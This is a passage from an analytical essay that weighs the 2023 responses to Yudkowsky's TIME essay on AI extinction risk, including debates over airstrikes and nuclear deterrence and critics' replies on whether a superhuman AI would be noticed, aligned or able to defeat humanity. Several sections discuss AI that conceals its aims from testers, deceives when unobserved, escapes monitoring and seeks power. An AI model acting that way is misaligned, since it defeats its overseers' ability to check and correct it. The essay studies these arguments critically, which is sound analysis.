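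Solana ended by telling Yudkowsky to stop: "You're going to get someone killed." This is in tension with his argument from inaction, which treated Yudkowsky's restraint as evidence against his honesty. Now Solana objected to Yudkowsky speaking at all, because strangers might turn violent. The two charges do not strictly contradict each other, since Solana was worried that unstable readers might believe what Yudkowsky did not. But Yudkowsky had asked governments to act, while Solana told his own readers that the bombers were the ones who really believed, and that claim could also give an unstable person a reason for violence.

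The warning is about what the essay might lead readers to do. The attacks of April 2026 revived the fear that a reader might kill someone, but such a killing would not be evidence about whether superhuman AI is dangerous.

### The atmosphere in 1942

Solana offered one historical case, from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a single atomic explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere and turn the planet into a small sun. In Solana's account, other clever people met the idea with terror and ridicule, and the physicist Arthur Compton argued that even a minuscule risk of this was reason to stop the work. "It wasn't," Solana wrote. "Now we have nuclear power."

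He did not explain why the work went on. Teller feared that the heat of the bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion would release enough heat to set off more, until the reaction spread around the world. Such a reaction continues only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Hans Bethe and other physicists on the bomb project calculated that the burning air would radiate its energy away too quickly. Teller later helped write up the calculation.

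The story helps Solana in one way. An expert imagined the end of the world and was wrong, and if his colleagues had simply given in to the fear they would have abandoned the work for nothing. (Solana counted nuclear power among the results but not nuclear weapons, although his horror at Yudkowsky's proposals came largely from the risk of nuclear war.)

In another way, the comparison with the atomic bomb helps Yudkowsky. The physicists checked beforehand whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, rather than waiting for evidence of an impending apocalypse, because the first good evidence would have been the fire itself. They used equations that applied to the new bomb as well as to older experiments. Yudkowsky's second premise is that nobody can read a superhuman AI's aims in its numbers, so nobody can make an equivalent check. Solana had more or less accepted this when he called such systems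 incomprehensible.

The missing calculation is a problem for Yudkowsky too. Teller's fear was precise enough for a colleague to refute by calculation, whereas Yudkowsky offered TIME's readers analogies with chess and the 11th century, which nobody can check that way. The 1942 case therefore doesn't settle who was right about AI. It does suggest that a danger this serious warrants an attempt to calculate whether it is real, and that a company that can't make the calculation is in a worse position than the physicists were.

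Solana admitted that Teller's speculation was a single anecdote, but added that people who expect an AI apocalypse "have no anecdote in their favor at all." They could hardly have one, because nobody would be left to tell a story about a technology that had killed everyone.

### Matt Parlmer and Nicholas Thompson

Ferguson's column in Financial Advisor quotes Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool company GenFab, who wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky and "the other hardline anti-AI cultists" were "out of their depth", both in their grasp of the field's technical basics and in their emotional states. He added, "Many things are coming, Skynet is not one of them," referring to the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

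The remark about emotional states is about tone. The remark about technical basics is about the person making the claim. It could become an argument against the claim if Parlmer named a mistake, but he doesn't name one in the passage Ferguson quotes. The line about Skynet denies the claim without giving a reason. It also replaces Yudkowsky's scenario with a more familiar one, in which Skynet attacks people with nuclear weapons and killer robots.

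Parlmer did make one real argument. In Ferguson's paraphrase, shutting down AI research would deprive sick people of possible medical breakthroughs. The proposal does have this drawback. The exemption that Yudkowsky had considered for biology might have covered systems like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which Ferguson praises elsewhere in the column for working out the structures of around 200 million proteins. The objection is stronger against a ban on large general-purpose models, which might also have helped doctors and researchers. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's forecast will still favor the shutdown, because without it the patients would die anyway.

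Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, probably does not belong among the mockers. Ferguson writes that Thompson "agreed that Yudkowsky and other Luddites were overstating the risks", but the words he then quotes come from a message to The Atlantic's staff. In it, Thompson described using AI to make a children's book for his nine-year-old's birthday and urged his colleagues to set aside time to experiment.

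The quotation doesn't mention Yudkowsky, the essay or the risk of extinction. Thompson told the same story at an industry event that autumn. According to Paul Holmes (2023), he said he tells his people they need not use AI in their work, "but please just learn." The staff message looks like the same advice. Ferguson may have seen more of the message than he quoted, but the label "Luddites" appears only in his own sentence.

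Thompson's later remarks also don't fit the label well. In Long Lead's *Running on AI*, an interview about his book on running, he called AI the best editorial tool ever and also "a force that could completely obliterate us." Student Life's *CEO of The Atlantic encourages “engaged optimism” about AI in WashU talk* (2026) reports that he urged students to use AI tools but warned that the tools are "fools" that still make things up. His views may have changed since 2023, so these remarks don't prove what he thought when the essay came out. Still, a cheerful note about stuffed bears is poor evidence that he was scoffing at the essay.

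### Tyler Cowen on intelligence

The economist Tyler Cowen, another Bloomberg columnist, took the essay's bluntness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent. He concluded that people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. The remark is easier to find in paraphrase than in Cowen's own words, so its exact wording and tone are uncertain.

Cowen's remark is ostensibly about Yudkowsky's tone, which Cowen uses to lower the reader's opinion of him. It also conflicts with Solana's theory that people predicted extinction to look clever, since Cowen thought that saying so this plainly made Yudkowsky look less clever. The New Statesman (2025) was still making fun of Yudkowsky's reputation for brilliance when it reviewed his book.

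Cowen's second thought is more interesting because it bears on the third premise, that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity. If someone as clever as Yudkowsky can misjudge his audience, intelligence may bring less power than he supposes. Cowen has long thought that very high intelligence is overrated in people. *Is the universe legible to intelligence* (Joy, 2024) quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on a later interview in which Cowen doubted that future models would become vastly more intelligent and suggested that "maybe the universe is not that legible." In other words, much of the world may be hard to analyze however clever the analyst is. Mowshowitz called this "superintelligence denialism" and connected it to Cowen's low opinion of brilliant people.

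One man's clumsy essay is very weak evidence for that idea. Superhuman AI, as Yudkowsky means it, would outperform people at judging an audience as well as at mathematics, so a brilliant but tactless person is the wrong model for it. The suggestion that a more intelligent writer would have kept his real views to himself is also uncomfortable, because if intelligence leads people to hide what they think, it might lead machines to do the same. Yudkowsky's main example of a problem that testing will miss is an AI that conceals its aims.

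Cowen also argued more directly. Ferguson quotes him asking how much a six-month pause on social media in 2006 would have taught anyone about its harms, and whether Chinese companies would join a pause on AI. Those are fair questions for the signers of the open letter, but Yudkowsky wanted a shutdown that lasted longer than six months and included China.

### When it is reasonable to judge the source

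The attention to Yudkowsky himself can be defended. Few readers of TIME could work out for themselves whether alignment will take 30 years, and when people cannot check a claim, they reasonably ask who is making it, as they do with doctors and mechanics. Yudkowsky also invited the question by saying that many researchers who knew the subject agreed with him, while leaving out much of the reasoning that would have let readers judge without trusting anyone. A critic who asks whether he deserves that trust is responding to part of the essay.

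*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* questions his credibility properly, by citing old predictions that readers can check and weigh, which they can't do with the word "cultist". The post first gives two reasons to take his estimates seriously: he has probably thought about the topic more than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. It then describes a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology from each stage of his career, and finds no obvious sign that he had learned from the earlier ones. It concludes that this record at least cancels out the reasons for deferring to him. Its author later had second thoughts about that conclusion, and would have either dropped it or defended it more explicitly.

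Solana came closest to this when he recalled hearing Yudkowsky say in person that everyone would be dead by 2027 or so. That is the right kind of evidence, but it rests on Solana's memory of a conversation, and the date has not yet passed.

If arguments are to be judged by their source, the other side's sources matter too. Ferguson noticed that AI's defenders all seemed to have money in it, and Solana is himself a technology investor. By the same test, the strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's second premise came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had admitted the limits of their own safety methods. Some readers might suspect the companies of advertising how powerful their products would be, but these were still awkward admissions to make about something they planned to build. Solana, who wanted more openness from these companies, did not mention the admissions.

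## Was it fair to call the essay a call for violence or nuclear war?

Solana and others treated the essay as a call for violence. Still others went further and wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments to make nuclear threats. The charges come from the essay's two passages on enforcement. In one, Yudkowsky tells governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In the other, he wants nuclear-armed allies to announce that they will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if nothing less will reduce the danger from large training runs.

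Critics have taken these passages to call for at least one of four things:

- private violence, in which individuals attack AI companies or their staff
- airstrikes under a treaty, in which governments that have agreed to a ban bomb a data center built in defiance of it
- accepting a risk of retaliation, in which those governments go ahead even if the country they bomb might answer with nuclear weapons
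- first use, in which they threaten or attack that country with nuclear weapons themselves

The essay plainly calls for governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. It doesn't support private violence, since the surrounding sentences are about intelligence services, diplomacy and allied countries.

The nuclear passage is harder to interpret. Running a risk of nuclear exchange usually means accepting that one may happen, not starting it, so the natural reading is that Yudkowsky wanted governments to accept the risk of retaliation. But he did not say who would fire first, and he had just asked governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. A hurried reader could conclude that he wanted nuclear threats, and some readers in his own online community seem to have done so.

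### The clarifications of 30 and 31 March

Yudkowsky responded on Twitter, and some reprints of the TIME essay include his response. On 30 March he argued that all politics rests on force, since people who break a law go to jail and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He said that a treaty that works may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit such consequences, and said he had been frank so that honest opponents could argue that his treaty wasn't worth them. But he objected to the word "violence" because people who say they oppose violence don't usually mean that they oppose police or taxes. He thought the difference between lawful and unlawful force was important, even though lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force can sometimes be defended.

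He returned to this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that a well-run state makes its force predictable, so that people can learn the rules and avoid it. For example, someone who pays their taxes can expect not to be shot.

This answers the charge of private violence. It is less convincing about the airstrikes, because people call even lawful wars violent, and bombing a data center would probably kill technicians and guards who had no say in what it was for. Yudkowsky also conceded that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them, so he can't excuse the airstrikes on the ground that they would probably never happen. It is therefore fair to say that he called for governments to use violence under certain conditions,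 but it is misleading to leave out the governments and the conditions.

On 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He said that if such a country builds a data center that might kill everyone, the allies should destroy it with conventional weapons, even if the country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. He supported keeping the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

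He also argued that governments should say in advance what would make them use force. Suppose the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a large training run could kill everyone, and Russia promises to answer any attack on its data center with nuclear weapons. If Russia expects the allies to back down, but they feel they have to strike, the result is a war that a plain warning might have prevented. Yudkowsky added that the warning would matter even if the allies were wrong about AI, because their beliefs would determine whether they struck.

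He wrote that a lack of such clarity was how both world wars started. The second is a doubtful example, because Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939. That August the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to Hitler that he wanted no repeat of the misunderstanding that some people blamed for 1914. Hitler invaded anyway. In 2026 Yudkowsky cited the view that Hitler had mistaken the polite phrases of British diplomats for softness. Another common explanation is that Hitler understood the warning but didn't believe it, since Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before. If so, clarity is not enough, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power over a computing facility would also be hard to believe.

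### The paraphrases

Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, represents the essay more accurately than the article beneath it does. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, and he thought that superhuman AI built under present conditions would cause extinction. Someone who holds both views would choose nuclear war, which some people would survive, over building that AI. But the headline leaves out extinction, so Yudkowsky seems to prefer nuclear war to a piece of technology for no apparent reason.

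The Vice article says Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology." That is a threat of first use, and it is not in the essay. It later says he urged governments to go as far as all-out nuclear war to stop AI. The essay ranks nuclear war as a lesser disaster than extinction by AI, but it does not tell governments to start one. Among its smaller errors, the article describes the essay's cap on computing power as a cap on "power draw", which would mean electricity. The article does quote both contested passages at length, so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference.

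The science writer Adam Becker repeated the nuclear version of the charge in 2025, when he said that governments would enforce the ban with a nuclear threat. Yudkowsky had denied this two years earlier, and it misstates what he asked for. Becker does have a point in a weaker sense, because the plan relies on nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation, though not to attack data centers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagined North Korea, which he said had about 50 nuclear bombs, building a data center in secret. He doubted that it would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for them", presumably given the far larger arsenals of the United States and China.

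Futurism quoted the airstrike line correctly and did not mention the nuclear passage. But it summarized Yudkowsky's solution, in its own words, as shutting everything down "by any means necessary." That phrase removes every limit in his proposal and would allow a truck bomb or a nuclear strike.

Solana reduced the essay to three demands, the last being to track GPUs and "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters, including any nuclear power." The essay calls for being willing to strike data centers, not countries, if all else fails. Solana's list includes a worldwide moratorium but omits the international agreements that would create it, so the reader can't tell who would do the bombing or on what authority.

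Solana was right, though, on the most alarming point. The words "including any nuclear power" are Solana's, but Yudkowsky had confirmed on 31 March, before the column appeared, that this was what he meant. Solana accused him of trying to "obfuscate" his statements since the essay came out, although on this question Yudkowsky had made them clearer.

Other writers summarized the essay accurately and briefly. Data Center Dynamics' trade-press report *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* put the sentence in its headline and kept the word "rogue". Every's *A Primer on AI Doom for People Who Don't Yet Wear Fedoras* described a multinational shutdown and the "lawful destruction" of rogue data centers. The word "lawful" is, if anything, too generous, because the essay doesn't call the strikes lawful and it is doubtful that they would be.

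Yudkowsky complained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that opponents had made up quotations in which he called for bombing or nuking data centers. He is right about nuking, but he is right about bombing only when the phrase is presented as a quotation, because destroying a building by airstrike is bombing it. His better complaint is that the short version leaves out the ban and the governments enforcing it, and so suggests a man attacking one data center with a truck bomb while the others keep running. He said that TIME had given him only a day to write the piece and that he thought he had worded that part carefully.

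### Zvi Mowshowitz's defense

Mowshowitz defended the essay at length within days. He argued that every law depends on somebody's willingness to use force. Just as police are willing to shoot bank robbers to deter robberies, he reasoned, governments would be willing to bomb a data center to deter anyone from building one. He wrote that in ordinary speech, a "call for violence" means a call for unlawful violence, or for launching a war or some other imminent attack. He accused critics of confusing a last resort for enforcing a treaty with a demand to start bombing now.

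His definition is a good defense against the charge that the essay called for private violence. It is a weaker defense of the airstrikes, because it counts a call to launch a war as a call for violence, and bombing another country's territory is an act of war. The remaining defense is that Yudkowsky called for war only under certain conditions and hoped it could be avoided.

Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had made the only sane proposal for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs, but he was less certain of extinction himself and saw more ways for people to survive. He wanted worldwide limits on training runs and expected that governments could enforce them and would be unlikely to have to bomb anything, partly because he thought a deal would suit China. He would have left both contested sentences out of the essay, though he did not say that Yudkowsky was wrong to include them. He thought at least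 two of Yudkowsky's later answers to hypothetical questions were incorrect and unwise.

He complained that the loudest critics had avoided the main question. Many readers had considered the risk from AI for the first time, he wrote, but others treated the airstrikes as proof that nobody needed to discuss whether superhuman AI would kill people. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a proposal can be monstrous even if the danger it addresses is real. Someone who accepts the danger but rejects the airstrikes has a reason to look for a different solution.

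The complaint is slightly unfair to Vice, which spent most of its article on nuclear war but also argued that existing AI systems are "stochastic parrots," programs that string words together by statistical pattern and have no mind. Critics also had reason to discuss enforcement, since Yudkowsky had included it in the essay and invited people to argue that it would do too much harm.

### Treaties, the UN Charter and Osirak

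Yudkowsky's reply to the charge of violence depends on the airstrikes being lawful force. Under existing international law, most of them would not be, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it and the essay's airstrikes would target a country that has not. Yudkowsky accepted this on 31 March. He wrote that an alliance declaring its intent to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary", and that TIME had not presented his plan as conventional diplomacy. The word "rogue" obscures this problem, since a country that never joined the ban has broken no promise. A published warning would make the force predictable, which Yudkowsky values in law, but it would not make the force lawful.

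The United Nations Charter forbids its members to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. A country may defend itself against an armed attack, and the Security Council may authorize force to deal with a threat to peace. Building a data center is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but here nobody would be planning one, and the builders would expect to survive. Because the Charter also covers threats, even announcing the red line could violate it.

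The Security Council offers a way round the problem because it can impose obligations on every UN member, including countries that have signed no treaty about AI. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so all five would have to agree, or at least not object. They might do so in the case of North Korea, Yudkowsky's example in 2026. His example in 2023 was Russia, which would veto an attack on itself.

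His precedent for striking an outsider was Israel's air strike of 7 June 1981, which destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. He argued that without the strike Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. He did not mention that the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack twelve days later. Resolution 487 called it a clear violation of the UN Charter, although Israel had claimed self-defense.

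Osirak is also a poor match for Yudkowsky's plan. Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, attacked Iraq, which had. Israel acted alone and by surprise, while Yudkowsky wanted an alliance that warned everybody in advance. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the attack doesn't show how a nuclear power would respond.

Even the strike's benefit is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's work before 1981 was not a determined effort to build a bomb, and that the strike led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret one. A government that lost a data center to an airstrike might likewise build the next one under a mountain.

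Someone who accepts the five premises probably won't find the legal objection decisive. Governments wrote the Charter to prevent wars and weren't considering a datacenter that could kill everyone on Earth. But the objection means Yudkowsky can't rely on people's ordinary respect for law enforcement. He has to defend the airstrikes as a justified exception to the law, which is harder.

### Nuclear brinkmanship

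Vice's argument about war was better than its argument about the essay's wording. It argued that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other's territory, a war would follow. The Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and it was hard to imagine a milder response to an airstrike on San Antonio. Yudkowsky wanted China in the agreement, so this could happen only if one of the two countries had refused to join or had left. But they are also the two countries best able to build the AI he feared, and a ban that couldn't be enforced against either of them would achieve little.

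Brinkmanship means deliberately accepting a shared risk of war in the hope that the other side will back down first. It can go wrong. If China gave the United States six months to close its AI laboratories or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, an American president would almost certainly refuse, if only because giving in would invite another ultimatum. The government might move its data centers underground and speed up its AI research to try to find a defense, paying less attention to safety than before. The threat would then have increased the danger from AI as well as the danger of war. There is little reason to expect Russia or China to react differently to a similar American threat.

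A world that feared AI this much would have options other than airstrikes. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could cut off a country's supply long before it finished a large cluster. They could also impose sanctions or spend enormous sums on alignment. Yudkowsky did not reject such measures, and in 2026 he wrote that diplomacy should come first. But in the essay he went straight from tracking GPUs to airstrikes, which made the strikes look like the ordinary means of enforcement.

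Accepting some risk of nuclear war is still not absurd. NATO members accept it by promising to defend one another against Russia. The Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel to Yudkowsky's plan than Osirak is. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, although the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and Cuba had broken no treaty by accepting Soviet missiles. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, but few people would say he had called for nuclear war.

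The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles only after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, American ships also dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A clear red line did not protect either side from that kind of accident.

### The arithmetic

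Haldar objected in *AI doomers will doom us* that Yudkowsky was willing to doom humanity for real to prevent a theoretical doom. Vice similarly contrasted nuclear weapons, which exist, with a dangerous AI that might never come. But a nuclear war that starts with an airstrike on a data center is also hypothetical, so the two disasters should be compared by how likely each one is and how many people it would kill.

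Let p be the chance that a rogue training run would kill everyone if nobody stopped it, and q the chance that a strike on the data center would start a nuclear war. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most of them through hunger, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some other researchers expect less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, so the figure may be too high.

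In a world of eight billion people, leaving the data center alone would result in 8p billion expected deaths. Bombing it would result in 5q billion, assuming for now that the strike removes the danger from AI completely. Bombing would result in fewer expected deaths if q is less than 1.6 times p.

| Chance that the run kills everyone (p) | Expected deaths without a strike | A strike costs fewer lives if the chance of nuclear war (q) is |
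|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 billion | anything, even 100 percent |
| 0.05 | 400 million | below 8 percent |
| 0.001 | 8 million | below 0.16 percent, or 1 in 625 |

Suppose a strike has a one in ten chance of starting a war, so that the expected death toll is 500 million. Someone who puts p at 0.9 would see that as a small fraction of the 7.2 billion expected deaths from doing nothing. Someone who puts p at 0.001 would expect the strike to kill about 60 times as many people as it saved. These two people could agree completely about nuclear war and still think each other mad. Much of the anger about the airstrikes may therefore come from a disagreement about AI. A critic who thinks p is tiny is right to find the proposal appalling, but the criticism depends on good reasons for that estimate.

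People can also easily overestimate p, the chance that one particular run kills everyone. Someone can be nearly certain that superhuman AI would be fatal without thinking that any given cluster will produce it, and Yudkowsky wrote only that a laboratory might reach that point without noticing. His best reply is that a ban that tolerates one violation will soon have to tolerate others, so p should include whatever follows if the ban collapses. That is reasonable, but it makes p a forecast about politics as well as technology.

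The strike might also fail, or only delay the work. If it removed only half of the danger, someone who puts p at 0.001 would need the chance of war to be about half as large, below 0.08 percent, for a strike to be worthwhile. For someone at 0.9, a strike would still be the better choice even if war were certain. That ought to worry people who are very confident about p, because a high enough p would justify almost anything under this calculation, and a mistake in p would kill billions of people.

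The calculation leaves out legal and moral limits on force, which exist partly because people who feel certain are often wrong. It treats the killing of a guard at a data center the same as a death an AI might have caused later, although governments would have chosen to kill the guard. It also leaves out people not yet born, whose loss would add greatly to the harm of extinction and somewhat less to the harm of a war with survivors.

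The evidence for a strike could also be wrong. The essay has governments act when "intelligence says" that a country is building a GPU cluster, but in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. From the outside, a cluster for training AI looks much like any other large data center. A strike based on wrong intelligence would carry the same risk of war without reducing the danger from AI.

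Finally, q would depend on what governments said and did beforehand. If the other side believed the threat, the allies might never have to carry out a strike, which is what Yudkowsky hoped for. Otherwise, they could have to choose between going to war and letting a country break the ban, and if they backed down once, the next country would have less reason to believe them.

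## Did the critics of 2023 answer the essay's technical premises?

Few of the writers who responded in spring 2023 gave a reason to think that Yudkowsky was wrong about AI. Moral objections to the airstrikes did not address that question. The fullest arguments that he was wrong came from the economist Robin Hanson, the science writer Michael Shermer and, later in the year, Tyler Cowen.

Of the three, only Hanson responded to the essay soon after it appeared. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), published in Quillette on 14 April, he quoted the essay's forecast that everyone would die and argued against a moratorium. His piece makes six signed responses from that spring, with those of Strom, Solana, Thierer, Ferguson and Bailey. Shermer also began with the essay in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, but Skeptic, the magazine he founded, did not publish the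 piece online until July 2024. Several of his reasons for doubt go back to an earlier column, excerpted by Edge as *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), so they address the wider case for AI risk rather than the TIME essay in particular. In his column, Cowen names Yudkowsky but not the essay, and asks whether AI makes the world more dangerous on balance.

### Would a laboratory notice?

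Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's first premise, that a laboratory could train a superhuman AI without noticing. He wrote that large organizations supply most AI, and that they monitor and test it in great detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment AI causes. He thought it quite unlikely that the owners of a powerful and very profitable system would miss a radical change in it.

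But testers find only what they think to look for. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 percent by adding the words "Let's think step by step." The model already had the ability, but the standard prompt had not revealed it. A superhuman mind, unlike a skill at school arithmetic, would presumably show itself in many ways at once, so Hanson may well be right that a laboratory would notice something. It is less clear whether the laboratory would understand what it had noticed, and stop.

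The premise also fails if superhuman AI is too far off for anyone to reach by accident. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) came close to saying this on 30 May in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They were responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction, not to Yudkowsky, and wanted governments to put the harms of existing AI first. They believed that most of the signers expected runaway AI to require a significant scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. If it did, the next large training run would be safe. But they were guessing at the signers' views and did not argue that those views were correct.

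Lazar and colleagues were also unusually consistent. They wrote that if the signers did think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry's leaders should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. Yudkowsky wanted roughly the same thing, but they disagreed with him about whether these systems posed that danger.

### Would it care about people?

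Hanson answered the second premise by arguing that the makers and users of an AI already choose its values, at least roughly. They see those values in its everyday behavior and can test them by putting it in unusual situations. They also suffer most of the harm when it misbehaves, so they have good reason to keep checking.

GPT-4 gives this some support. After OpenAI trained it with human feedback, it was far more helpful and less offensive than the raw model. But that shows only how it behaved while people could correct it, and Premise 2 is about what a much stronger system would do when they no longer could. Hanson conceded that AIs might act deceptively "when they can get away with it," but replied that people do the same, which is why we monitor them. Monitoring people works because those who do it are about as clever as the people they monitor.

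Shermer expected AI to learn to care on its own. He borrowed an argument from the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings cannot want anything. Once an AI has wants, Chorost argues, people can reward and punish it, and it will have to develop a moral sense to survive in a world that humans run. Shermer also cited the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison of reason to an escalator, which carries anyone who steps onto it toward concern for others.

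The claim about feelings conflicts with an example from Shermer's own essay. A few pages earlier, he described IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without enjoying it or even knowing that it was playing. If Watson could do that, a machine can steer toward an outcome without feeling anything.

The claim about punishment is doubtful too. A cashier who is honest only when the manager is watching has learned to avoid getting caught, not that theft is wrong. The escalator also in effect denies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Müller and Cannon had made a more careful objection of that kind in 2021. Shermer expected machines to step onto the escalator because they would need to bargain in a human-dominated economy and would meet resistance if they behaved badly, but these incentives would last only as long as humans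 dominate.

Cowen wrote that he was optimistic about aligning AI with human interests, then turned to what he called more fundamental objections. Solana, despite his mockery, more or less accepted that the systems were incomprehensible.

### Would it defeat humanity?

The third premise attracted the most argument. Hanson wrote that economists do not think kindness is the main thing that stops people from robbing and killing one another now. Most working adults could try to kill all the retired people and take their property. They don't, he argued, because they fear punishment, such a plot is hard to coordinate, and one mass robbery might make it easier for others to rob them later. He expected the same considerations to restrain even AIs that had no love for humanity.

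This is the critics' best objection, because it gives an AI a reason to behave even if it doesn't care about people. But workers also hope to retire one day, and many have retired parents. More importantly, no group of workers is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Hanson himself wrote that any coalition might attempt such a grab if it thought it had enough force, even temporarily.

The disagreement is therefore over whether an AI, or a group of them, would ever be that strong. Yudkowsky pictured a single alien civilization against humanity, while Hanson pictured many companies with many AIs of similar ability, each checking the others, in a world of "lawful capitalism". Hanson's picture depends on progress being gradual enough that nobody gets far ahead, and on AIs not finding it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. Shermer's argument about punishment and Hanson's argument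 about law share a weakness, because both depend on humans, or AIs on their side, keeping the power to punish, and premise 3 is that they will lose it.

Hanson considered the most overwrought fear to be the one he and others call "foom". In this scenario, an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working until the AI is many orders of magnitude more capable. The AI also becomes an agent that pursues its own goals, and those goals change radically without its owners noticing. Hanson put the chance of all this at much less than one percent, because sudden leaps, broadly useful techniques and long-kept secrets are each rare in the history of technology, and the combination of all three is even rarer.

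Hanson's argument is a good one against foom, the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself, but the TIME essay doesn't mention self-improvement. Hanson had been debating foom with Yudkowsky since 2008 and was continuing that debate here. In the essay, a large training run can produce a dangerous AI directly. The AI's goals don't have to change either, because premise 2 implies that they may have been wrong from the start. An AI does have to act as an agent to be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky describes, and Hanson doubted that capable AIs naturally become agents. Companies have since built agents on purpose because customers want them.

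Hanson also anticipated the reply that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies caution. He compared this reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice, and said the reply assumes that society can delay progress without losing it. In his view, fear-driven regulation had held back nuclear power for seventy years. That is a serious loss, and it is one reason it matters whether the chance of extinction is one in a thousand or one in two.

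Shermer's treatment of premise 3 is odd, because he explains the missing part of Yudkowsky's argument better than Yudkowsky did and then answers a different argument. Drawing on a book by the filmmaker James Barrat, he sets out the case for instrumental convergence, though not under that name. He then writes that evolution gave us anger and fear to help us survive, and that machines will have no need of them. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that AI pessimists project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects robots to crave power for its own sake. But a paperclip machine that buys up all the steel does so because it needs steel to make paperclips, not out of ambition.

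He also repeats Pinker's charge that the case for doom is self-refuting. It requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". The second half misses the worry that the AI might understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Similarly, people understand that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraception.

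None of these replies was new. Shermer had made an earlier version of the case in Skeptic, and *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) called it "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" that had little to do with the actual problems of AI safety. Shermer's later essay engages more with the literature and recommends a paper from the Center for AI Safety as a guide to the risks worth discussing. One of the four risks in that paper is that AIs might drift from their goals, seek power and hide that they are doing so.

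He closes his list with the engineer Alan Winfield, who pointed out that the disaster requires several things to happen in turn. People must build an AI equal to a human. That AI must then fully understand how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence, and start to consume resources. Finally, people must fail to shut it down. Winfield concluded that the risk is improbable, though not impossible.

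Multiplying probabilities does shrink them, but how much depends on the numbers, and Winfield gives none in the passage that Shermer quotes. If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 59 percent. Two of his steps may also be unnecessary, since human engineers could make the system superhuman without it understanding or improving itself.

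Others asked how a program could physically kill anyone. Solana called the emailed DNA "magic", Strom imagined an attack on infrastructure, and Ferguson replaced the hostile machine with one that drives people mad. In the same column, Ferguson described the DNA example as "in effect waging biological warfare on us", an idea that is easier to grasp than molecular manufacturing and probably easier to believe.

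The economics blogger Noah Smith had looked most systematically at how AI could destroy humanity, three weeks before the essay came out. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he listed six ways that humanity could end, among them nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a large language model to bring any of them about. He argued that a chatbot can't launch missiles unless someone builds a very badly designed launch system, and that it can tell a terrorist only what a determined reader could find anyway. If it tried to talk people into destroying themselves, it would be competing with cults and despots. But he was writing about language models as they then were, and explicitly allowed that some future AI with general abilities "might indeed kill us all". So his post doesn't contradict premise 3, only the belief that ChatGPT was about to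 kill people, which Smith acknowledged Yudkowsky did not hold.

### Is there only one try?

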